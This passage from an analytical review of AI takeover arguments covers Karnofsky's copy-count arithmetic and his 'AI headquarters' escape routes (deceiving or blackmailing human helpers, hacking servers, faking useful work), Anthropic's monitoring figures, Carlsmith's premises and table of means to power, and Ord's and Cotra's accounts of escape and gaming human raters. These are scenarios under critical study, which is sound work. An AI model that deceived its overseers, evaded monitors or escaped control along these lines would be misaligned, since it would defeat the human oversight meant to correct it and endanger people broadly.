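But nobody has come close to a training run of 10^30 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, which is 2,000 times less. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computation each copy needs, that would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year.

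Newer figures also provide a check on how much computing Karnofsky assumed a human-level AI would need. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, a piece of text averaging three-quarters of a word. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 8.4 tokens a second. A copy of GPT-5 producing text at that pace would use 20 to 120 times fewer operations than Karnofsky assumed. However, a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, so matching a person's output would take much more computing. The table shows the calculation for each assumption, including an estimate of the human brain's computing by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was also at Open Philanthropy.

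| Operations to train | Operations a second for one copy | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^14 (Karnofsky) | 320 million |
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^15 (Carlsmith's brain estimate) | 32 million |
| 2 × 10^29 (largest run Epoch AI thinks possible by 2030) | 10^14 | 63 million |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 8.4 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^12 (GPT-5 at the pace of human thought) | 3 to 19 million |
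| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 2.8 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 (GPT-5 on METR's tasks) | 90,000 to 5.7 million |

Karnofsky's running cost is near the high end of the range from METR's tasks, so that estimate was cautious. His enormous total comes from the size of the training run. The totals in the last two rows are probably too high, because they combine one company's training run with another's running costs, and because chips fall well short of their rated speed when they run models. Epoch AI assumes they reach only 5 to 30 per cent of it.

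Better models may also need more computation to run. *Counting AGIs* describes a calculation by Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, who estimated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at about ten words a second each. He assumed that a model trained with 100 times as many operations would have ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and so would need ten times as much computation to run. The number of copies would then rise only with the square root of the number of training operations. A training run of 10^30 operations would give about 55 million copies at once. Karnofsky assumes a fixed amount of computation per copy, which implies about a billion copies for a run of the same length.

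Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to how many copies of a model a developer could run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, newer reasoning techniques let developers cut the compute used in the main stage of training about tenfold without losing performance. Karnofsky's calculation would then give about a tenth as many copies, even though the developer still had access to the same computers.

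### Would any money be left to run them?

Commenters on the essay asked whether a developer that had just spent its budget on training could afford to run the trained system. If 99 per cent of the money went on training, the other 1 per cent would be enough to run about 3 million copies for a year. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would pay at least as much again once it worked. He added that, as computing became cheaper, somebody would soon have twice the resources the training had needed.

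This objection is stronger than it first appears because of the cost. At the 2021 price of about a dollar for 10^17 operations, a run of 10^30 would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of a year's world output. Prices have been halving every two and a half to four years. If that continues, the run would cost between $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the whole industry's yearly investment in AI infrastructure close to $1 trillion, so one such run looks possible, but paying for the same computing twice would be a serious decision even for a government.

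But developers don't use all their computing for training. Epoch AI estimated that about 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went on running models for users. The objection might halve Karnofsky's number or delay it by a year or two, but it doesn't reduce it a hundredfold.

### How many workers, and how fast

Counting existing computers avoids some of the problems with using training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" in late 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It started from about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the 240,000 tokens that a person thinks in an eight-hour day gives 80 million workers, while dividing by the tokens GPT-5 needs on METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. The 7 million figure combines both methods. It covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean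 that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by the brain's, which gave about 100,000 workers. It describes this as about 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but by its own figures the gap is about 70 times. Either way, the choice of method affects the estimate more than any detail within a method.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each H100 can in theory perform 1,979 trillion simple operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs, all the world's AI chips could run about 400 million copies at once, or 20 to 120 million at realistic efficiency. His "several hundred million" copies, a figure he meant for a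 single developer in 2036, already roughly matches the theoretical limit for all the world's AI chips.

Estimates based on token output are lower. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40 per cent of the world's supply, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second when running a large open model. The low figure applies when the model must keep a long document or work history in context, as an agent doing a whole job usually must. At the rate GPT-5 uses tokens on METR's tasks, 500 million tokens a second would support 2 to 18 million AI workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post and a much weaker source, estimates 6.8 million worldwide, based partly on how many AI workers customers' spending would pay for.

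Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to both Mint and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. That is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, but several times the workforce of most AI companies.

If computing capacity for running models keeps growing 3.4 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has been, an AI population of 300 million would match the world's working-age population in a little over two years. A population of 7 million would take about five and a half. Better software or the reinvestment that Karnofsky describes could shorten these times, and a limited supply of chips could lengthen them. Epoch AI expects that once the top companies use most of the world's AI chips, they will be able to grow only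 about as fast as the industry makes new chips. Even an AI company with unlimited money would face this limit, because it could only outbid others for computers that already exist.

Speed is a separate advantage that Karnofsky's basic calculation doesn't rely on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI systems to absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its computing power, mostly using specialised chips. Each copy would do a year's thinking in about a week. A million such copies could do as much work as 50 million at human speed if the work can be divided up, and they would be far better at a plan that one mind has to think through in order.

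However, a model that generates text faster than people think doesn't necessarily finish work faster, because it may use more tokens to reach an answer. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, about four times the speed of human thought. At that rate, GPT-5 would need between 48 minutes and eight hours to produce the tokens it uses on a task that takes a person an hour, if it produced them one after another.

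### Getting out of reach of the off switch

Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to unplug servers would make a takeover harder for hostile AI systems, but the appendix to his essay describes two ways the systems might get around this. One assumes that people create AI in huge numbers because it is profitable, and the other assumes that they hold back from doing so.

The version with huge numbers begins much as Christiano's scenario does, with AI systems that spread through companies, perhaps operate robots and military drones, and mostly behave well while they wait. If the plan became obvious too early, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are, so the AI systems need at least one protected base, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". He gives several ways to get one:

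- They recruit people by deception, blackmail or honest promises of better treatment later. These people rent servers and buy property in their own names, so to the authorities it looks like an ordinary business.
- They exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake the signs of useful work, so that the company goes on paying for their headquarters without knowing it.
- They use drones they already operate to defend some territory, or make a deal with a government.

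The base would earn money, buy computers and build factories. It could split across many sites or, like many small countries, become dangerous enough that nobody wants to attack it. People might see the AI systems there gathering resources and doing some unethical things, but be unable to tell how serious it was. Once the base was strong enough, AI systems elsewhere would join in. People could switch off the ones they caught, but would then struggle to get any use from their own servers and robots.

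Karnofsky says a huge population of AIs could live in a relatively small space, perhaps underground, but the electricity needed makes this doubtful. By his estimate of the computing power each copy needs, a million copies would need about 50,000 H100s working at full rated speed, or between 170,000 and a million at realistic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025, equal to 1.7 million H100s, drew 1.9 gigawatts. At that rate, the million copies would draw between 190 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts, as much as 150,000 to 900,000 American homes. If a copy needed 30 times less computing power, which is still within the range for GPT-5, a data centre of ordinary size would be enough. Future chips will also do more with each watt. A secret base therefore depends on copies that need little computing power, or on spreading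 them thinly across computers that already have a reason to be drawing electricity.

The other route begins in a world where people use only a tiny share of computers for human-level AI. Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky thanks for discussing the essay, describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, finds some human allies and starts earning money. The allies rent more servers, and to outsiders the operation looks like a computerised trading firm. Cautious deployment could therefore make a single escape more dangerous, because the AI would have little competition for server space. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes the same condition, often called a compute overhang, in which the right algorithms, once somebody has them, could run almost immediately on chips that already exist all over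 the world.

The world of 2026 looks more like the first route. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as the capacity to supply it, so an escaped AI would have to compete with paying customers for chips. However, OpenAI accounts for only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing, so most of it is outside any one developer's control. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argued that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid every other customer until such AI filled the world's data centres. Another replied that existing contracts and slow-moving customers would delay this. An AI could still try to steal computing time, and whether it would succeed depends on how well current systems can hack.

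A critic of takeover scenarios argued later in 2022 that recruiting people is also harder than the appendix suggests. Successful leaders such as Napoleon won loyalty through personal presence and accomplishments as well as intelligence, and an AI that communicates by text or video has less presence and fewer accomplishments. A human front man would become indispensable and could turn on the AI. Governments can freeze its bank accounts and blockade any territory it openly holds. A commenter replied that many people in history have ruled from behind the throne, and that the official ruler eventually got rid of some of them but not others.

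AIs might be able to get a base with much less deception than Karnofsky's scenario requires. One reader of his essay thought that competition between the United States and China would probably lead both governments to build AI sites with their own power supply and protection against missiles and spies, staffed by isolated people with strong national loyalties. In this speculative scenario, the AIs would not have to trick or bribe anyone into building a headquarters, because the state would build one to protect against foreign rivals.

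### Would people notice in time?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. A commenter replied that people would turn against the AI systems just as quickly. Civil wars involve many competing interests, but an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so people should find it easier to unite against it. The commenter didn't consider this a strong objection, given humanity's record on global problems.

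According to Anthropic's figures, an automatic monitor checks every action its AI agents try to take before it happens. Of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, though a blocked action may be a clumsy command rather than part of a plot. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. At the same rates, 300 million agents would give people half a million cases to review every week. They could hire more reviewers, but they would more likely leave most of the reviewing to AI, and in Karnofsky's scenario those AI reviewers would be working against them.

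### Why would the copies cooperate?

The numbers would matter much less if the AI systems didn't cooperate with one another. One commenter argued that powerful AI systems pursuing their goals to the extreme could come into conflict over very small differences. Another asked why systems built for different purposes wouldn't have goals as varied as people's. Karnofsky doesn't think the answer is clear. He thinks that if developers build all the systems by very similar methods, the probability that they share goals, or find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people, is at least reasonably high.

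Copies of a single model have the best chance of cooperating. They have the same training, so each can predict the others well, and developers will train them to work in teams because teams are useful. Even identical copies can have conflicting aims if each cares about its own task or survival, and copies that keep learning on the job will become less alike over time. Humans evolved together for hundreds of thousands of years and still struggle to make promises that others can rely on. AI systems may do better at this. Christiano argues that each system would join a takeover it expected the rest to join, and his argument doesn't require them to share a goal.

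Karnofsky gives a similar answer to the "balance of power" objection, which holds that many companies and governments will have AI, so none of them could bring down civilisation. He replies that the balance that matters is between all AI systems and all people, so a country's own AI won't protect it if the AI systems side with each other. This is right if step 5 is true, but it gives a reader who rejects step 5 no reason to reconsider. Rival systems would be a safeguard if they had conflicting goals and some of them warned people about the others, though the safeguard could be temporary. A commenter observed that human wars sometimes benefit a few animals without giving animals any more say over the world.

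Rivalry between countries is less reassuring than rivalry between AI systems. The reader who worked through the essay guessed that the first developer might have human-level AI to itself for six months to two years. During that time it would be under pressure to turn its lead into weapons, territory or better AI, and its rivals would be under pressure to catch up or attack. The second developer would have the least time for safety. The reader thought Karnofsky's conclusion didn't depend much on there being hundreds of millions of copies, and that it seemed plausible without them.

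### Are hundreds of millions of new workers any use?

If a commodity trading firm gained a million new employees on Monday, somebody would have to decide what they would do, in what order, and who would check the results. The same reader thought organising them would be easiest for identical jobs such as flying surveillance drones, and harder for office work, where people have to do things in the right order without getting in each other's way. Scientific research, which Karnofsky mostly has in mind, might divide up well enough to need little management. New products also need factories, trials, regulatory approval and customers. AI managers could supervise AI workers, and companies would have years to practise on weaker systems, but it is far from obvious that the copies would earn enough in their first year to drive the growth in step 4.

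Evidence from inside an AI company partly supports this doubt. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review has become the new bottleneck there. This illustrates Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the whole. If a tenth of the work still needs people at their old pace, even infinitely fast AI makes the job at most ten times faster. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output there, if the code was as good as before. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A doubling is a lot for one kind of tool, but it is far less than eightfold, and predicting it from the number of AI workers alone would be misleading.

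The critic of takeover scenarios argues more broadly that adding researchers doesn't always speed up science, because many fields have to wait for instruments, data and ideas. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but scientific progress hasn't clearly sped up. A new weapon also needs factories, materials and repeated testing. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and fit out.

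One commenter replied that prices in many industries fall predictably as people put more effort into them, so effort clearly matters. The commenter added that very capable minds can learn more from each experiment, and that an AI needs only one powerful technology in which thinking can mostly replace testing. They expected the passage from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots to take between a day and five years. But most of this reply relies on AI much smarter than people, and its example is nanotechnology, so it supports the older argument rather than Karnofsky's.

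Karnofsky assumes AI copies whose skills are like those of unusually well-paid people. He suggests they could build large amounts of military equipment, take control of other people's equipment by hacking, or develop biological weapons. The critic's objection applies to building equipment, since human-level engineers need years to build a fighter jet however many of them there are. Hacking mostly avoids this objection because the jets already exist. A biological weapon needs less industry than an air force, but the critic points out that the AI would want to be sure it worked the first time, which would mean years of laboratory research and tests on living things, including people.

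## Power-seeking without exotic technology: Carlsmith's six premises

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that AI systems would attack, and then worked out whether they would win. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also argues for the earlier steps: why companies would build systems capable of a takeover, why some of those systems would seek power, and why people would use them anyway. He divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so readers can see which step they doubt and how much that doubt changes the overall estimate.

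### The systems he has in mind

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
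- **Agentic planning.** The system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, much as a person plans a trip from New York to San Francisco.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world covers power over people. It could work out about as well as a person can what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but its model ends at the edge of the board.

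Carlsmith's argument avoids exotic technology largely because it concerns tasks that bring power "in today's world". People already get power from these tasks, so an AI could qualify without inventing a new kind of machine. An AI that was brilliant at hacking and nothing else could count, whereas Bostrom's superpowers require a lead over the rest of civilisation combined. Carlsmith accepts that this sets a low bar and that some systems that clear it might pose little threat even together. He also notes that the tasks that bring power can change as technology spreads, which was the point of the 1920 parody about an AI that does arithmetic over the telephone.

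### The premises and their probabilities

Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so Carlsmith can multiply them. All six premises refer to the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
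| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

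Carlsmith's main reason for premise 2 is that planning and broad understanding are useful. Many jobs that people would like to automate, such as running a company or a research programme, seem to need both. He leaves a 20 per cent chance that collections of specialised systems would do these jobs instead, partly because people have often wrongly predicted which human abilities a task requires.

Carlsmith's argument for premise 3 begins with the problem Christiano described, that measurable stand-ins can differ from what developers want. Carlsmith adds a second problem, which would remain even if developers measured exactly the right thing. Training keeps whatever performs well, and developers don't directly control what the system aims at. Evolution selected for passing on genes and produced people who use birth control. Similarly, a program trained to leave mazes whose exits always have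 a green arrow may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits.

A wrong objective only matters here if it leads to power-seeking. Carlsmith expects this because of instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so a system with a problematic objective will usually have a reason to seek power. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the hiders learned to drag blocks into place as barriers. When the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. The experiment shows how such behaviour can arise, but it is weak evidence of how hard prevention would be, because the simulated world was very simple and nobody was trying to train the players not to grab things.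 Carlsmith thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might go a long way, which is part of why he gives premise 3 only 40 per cent.

Carlsmith doesn't hold the total firmly. Low and high guesses for the premises gave him results from about 0.1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. A version with three premises (65, 35 and 20 per cent) also came to about 5 per cent. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as those caused by a system that escapes before anyone decides to use it. He summarised the argument in a lecture in March 2022, and that May he raised his estimate to over 10 per cent. He didn't specify which premises he had revised in the note recording the change.

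### Why people would hand them influence

People don't usually buy products that obviously misbehave. Carlsmith points out that if house-cleaning robots kept killing cats, there would be few of them. He therefore worries about systems that do excellent work during testing but would seek power in some later situation.

To explain the temptation, he imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees much more intelligent than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they do intellectual work in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer, and write winning business plans and military strategies. They don't care about helping people, and would seize power if that got them more food, but they cooperate when given the right rewards. Then a pandemic starts, and everyone knows the chimpanzees could design a vaccine quickly. Other people want to use them to win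 a senate race or make a billion dollars. People who refuse to use the chimpanzees lose to people who do. As more people use them around the world, the chimpanzees get opportunities they never had in the laboratory.

This gives a mind in a closed room a way to affect the outside world, as the courier and beaker did in Yudkowsky's scenario, and the chimpanzees don't have to trick anyone into letting them out. The example is less helpful about what happens next, because a chimpanzee has hands and can live without electricity. Another weakness is that people might find ways to use the vaccine designs without giving the chimpanzees any freedom. Carlsmith answers that the pressure would come from many people with different standards of caution, and that only some of them would have to give way.

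### The means of gaining power

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that would affect whether an AI's attempt to gain power succeeded. He offers them as illustrations and also names an obstacle for many of them.

| Means | What the AI would gain | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own abilities | New skills, or better ones | Needs computing power, data and real-world trial and error |
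| Secrecy | Time before people respond | Banks, governments and laboratories watch for trouble, and factories are hard to hide |
| Hacking | Computers, money, information and automated equipment | Defences will have improved by then too |
| Computing power | More copies, faster copies, or newly trained systems | Other users want it, and a chip factory costs billions |
| Money | Anything for sale | Depends on where the AI starts and who competes with it |
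| Automated infrastructure | Factories, vehicles, weapons and power grids that it can run directly | Depends on how much people have automated |
| New technology | Better chips, fast and precise manufacturing, new weapons | Laboratories, workers, experiments and time |
| Destruction | A way to kill people or threaten them | The world's infrastructure is built to suit humans |

The other three are human labour, social influence and coordination. An AI could use wages, promises, persuasion or threats to get people to work for it. It could interfere in politics and lawmaking, or back particular politicians, companies or terrorists. Copies of one system might share information far better than a human organisation can, and systems with fairly different objectives might still cooperate against people.

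Nanotechnology plays almost no part in Carlsmith's argument, and the word doesn't appear in the body of the report. The closest item on his list is "rapid and precise manufacturing", an example of a technology an AI might try to develop, and he adds that developing technology may take a lot of time and resources. A footnote mentions grey goo only as a comparison, along with germs and computer viruses. A power-seeking system is more like these than like a nuclear accident because it spreads, but unlike them it can plan. The weapons he mentions include biological, chemical and nuclear ones, and he also lists attacks on food, water and energy supplies. An AI with backup copies in many places might be hard to deter with nuclear weapons, since there would be no obvious target for retaliation.

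Carlsmith pays more attention than most earlier accounts did to what could stop an AI from taking power. An AI that beats every individual expert may still lose to an organisation of experts with good tools. People would also have AI on their side, including specialised systems that don't plan at all and others that remain under human control. Misaligned systems might fight one another or join forces. He warns against the assumption, which nanotechnology stories often relied on, that an AI better than humans can do anything physically possible.

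### What he does without

Carlsmith separates five claims about takeoff that often appear in stories of takeover: that it is fast, that it breaks sharply from earlier trends, that it leaves one group far ahead, that AI progress feeds on itself and explodes, and that a single system does this by repeatedly improving itself. Any of these could be true without the others. He assumes none of them, and thinks serious danger remains even if all five are false. He also thinks the basic argument has stayed much the same over the years, though some writers believe it has drifted.

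Carlsmith's argument also does not require one dominant AI. No single person or institution rules the Earth, but humans as a group control what happens to ordinary chimpanzees. He thinks humanity's position would be shaky if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways while also driving most scientific, technological and economic growth. Carlsmith himself points out that the comparison has a limit, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

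### From a trillion dollars to everyone

In Carlsmith's fifth premise, AI systems go from causing a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to permanently taking power from nearly everyone. In the Turry story, nanotechnology makes the takeover possible. Carlsmith asks why people might fail to stop the systems after such a warning, rather than telling a story of how the takeover would happen.

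One reason is that if safe systems are more expensive or less capable than risky ones, careful users fall behind, and so do people trying to use safe AI to fight risky AI. Like Christiano, Carlsmith worries that systems may behave well until rebellion is worth the risk, and that punishing them may only teach them not to get caught. He compares the problem to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and emissions were still a problem when Carlsmith wrote.

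There are reasons to expect a better response. A run of frightening failures could lead to recalls, laws, treaties and perhaps worldwide bans that look impossible beforehand. Accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, and people have largely avoided human cloning. People might also reach an uneasy arrangement to share power with AI systems they can't remove, though Carlsmith doubts it would last.

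Carlsmith's list of means replaces nanotechnology better in some roles than in others. An AI could get concealment and hardware by hiding copies of itself on other people's computers. Independence from human labour is harder to get, because either people must already have automated a great deal or the AI must keep a large workforce obeying it. Carlsmith expects much more automation by the time APS systems exist, but he doesn't show that it would be enough. His conclusion is about disempowerment, though, which may not require such independence, since rulers have often depended on the labour of people who had no power.

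*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) reduces the argument to four steps, the first of which assumes systems "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk". It omits the question of how such systems would take over, which Carlsmith's fifth premise at least leaves open to challenge.

If premise 5 were certain and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's total would rise from 5 to 13 per cent. A reader who is sure that molecular nanotechnology would let AI systems disempower humanity should therefore raise the total no further than that, unless the belief also changes the probabilities of the other premises. A reader who thinks ordinary means would almost never be enough to disempower humanity, and gives premise 5 only 5 per cent, gets a total of about 0.6 per cent.

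Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a fast takeoff, and none of its premises mentions takeoff speed. But speed still affects how likely he thinks the conclusion is. He says his doubts about premise 5 are strongest when progress is slow, because people then have time to notice failures and respond.

### What the reviewers doubted

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the report and published them with the reviewers' own probabilities. The table shows nine of the twelve, with Carlsmith's 2021 figures for comparison.

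| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
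| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Six of these nine reviewers gave premise 5 a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Several of the low overall estimates came from doubts about other premises. Wallace, a philosopher, gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would build APS systems by 2070. The software engineer thought that early warnings would probably prevent a trillion dollars of damage, but that if they didn't, disempowerment would very likely follow. The engineer also disliked the comparison with climate change, because far more people can emit carbon than can build advanced AI. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so they may not represent experts in general, but most of them found other parts of the argument harder to accept than the absence of a miracle technology.

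Aschenbrenner is the clearest exception. He thought correction would be fairly easy unless takeoff was very fast or many systems sustained a coordinated deception for a long time. He expected defenders to have better cybersecurity, control over computing power, and AI of their own, and he expected no single system to be far ahead. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance between aligned and misaligned AI, and to the chance that people would give AI systems power voluntarily. Nate Soares of MIRI gave an estimate above 77 per cent. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do enormous damage and still be stoppable, so there might be no useful warning between premise 4 and premise 5.

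Soares also objected to the form of the argument. Listing six premises that must all hold for catastrophe makes catastrophe look unlikely, but listing the requirements for survival would make survival look unlikely instead. He and Kokotajlo worried that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the overall estimate. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises, for example, multiply to about 44 per cent, well below the 65 per cent he gave overall. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem, but replies that presenting an argument in fewer steps can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

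### Would an AI want that much power?

Ben Garfinkel, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, traces the case for premise 3 back to instrumental convergence, and he doubted that idea as Carlsmith stated it. He thought it might prove easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a longer attack on the same point. He works from Carlsmith's 2025 restatement, which keeps the six premises and the 2070 date, and he separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

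1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but thinks the argument needs the third claim and that nobody has shown it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's report partly answers this by arguing that how much power someone seeks depends on how easily they can get it. Most people won't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. For a very capable AI, power might be easy to get. But crossing the street harms nobody, so the example doesn't settle what an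 agent with scruples would do.

Thorstad also argues that small mistakes in training aren't enough to support premises 4 and 5, which require an AI that cares far too little about disempowering people, or cares so much about something else that it would disempower them anyway. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not in a worrying way. Most real examples of misplaced goals come from simple programs, such as one that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

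That is good evidence that the model understands what people want. Carlsmith had already argued, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, that understanding isn't the hard part. Clever agents that are rewarded with bananas may learn exactly what counts as good behaviour and behave well to get bananas. It is hard to tell from a reply in a conversation whether an agent is like this or cares about what people want. Thorstad still has a fair point about the burden of proof, since the possibility of a hidden motive doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

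Much of the paper concerns a mathematical defence of instrumental convergence by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They treat power as the ability to do well under many possible goals. In their model an agent moves between states and collects a reward R in each, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

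where V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E averages over the goals it might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for merely being there already. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards. Shutdown is a state with no further options, so most goals favour avoiding it.

A simplified example shows how the counting works. Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of five places, one of which is shutdown, and each place gets a different reward at random. Shutdown gets the best reward one time in five, so the agent avoids it four times in five. Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland, in which he replaces only the shutdown state with 96 connected places where the agent does nothing but count sheep. By the same reasoning, the agent goes to Dreamland 96 times in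 a hundred. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make AI harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting places are much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to begin with. He adds that a theorem about most possible goals is little evidence about the goals that training produces, and that wanting to avoid shutdown is far from wanting to rule the world.

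The Dreamland objection seems right about the theorem, but Carlsmith mentions the theorem only in passing, as a formal version of a similar argument. Thorstad's demand for a strong motive also fits some takeover scenarios better than others. Carlsmith's premise 4 needs only some of the systems in use to seek power, not a wide range of intelligent agents. Premise 5 counts their efforts in aggregate, so no single system has to want control over humanity. A thousand systems that each want a little more money and a little less supervision could leave people with very little control, although it is less clear why the loss would be permanent if none of them wanted it to be.

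### Ord and Cotra

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes a takeover by a single AI. The AI gets onto the internet and hides backup copies on badly protected computers, so deleting the original would not stop it. It captures millions more machines, steals money from bank accounts, and pays, persuades or blackmails people into helping. Ord points out that human criminals have already done all of these things. In the last stage, which he regards as more speculative, the AI might improve itself, develop new weapons, manipulate the leaders of major powers, or have its human helpers use weapons of mass destruction. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century. Ord's early steps are more concrete than Carlsmith's, and Carlsmith borrows his point that the copies would be hard to eradicate. But Ord has the same difficulty explaining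 how the AI would get from a well-funded criminal network to control of the world.

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky used, gave more attention to the motive. Her 2022 report *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes an imaginary company that trains a model called Alex to do a wide range of computer work by rewarding whatever human judges rate highly. Cotra assumes that the company is racing its rivals and takes only obvious safety precautions. The judges make mistakes and have biases, so Alex sometimes gets higher ratings by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest. Once Alex understands how its training works, its best policy is to do whatever gets a high rating, including looking honest. Cotra calls this playing the training game.

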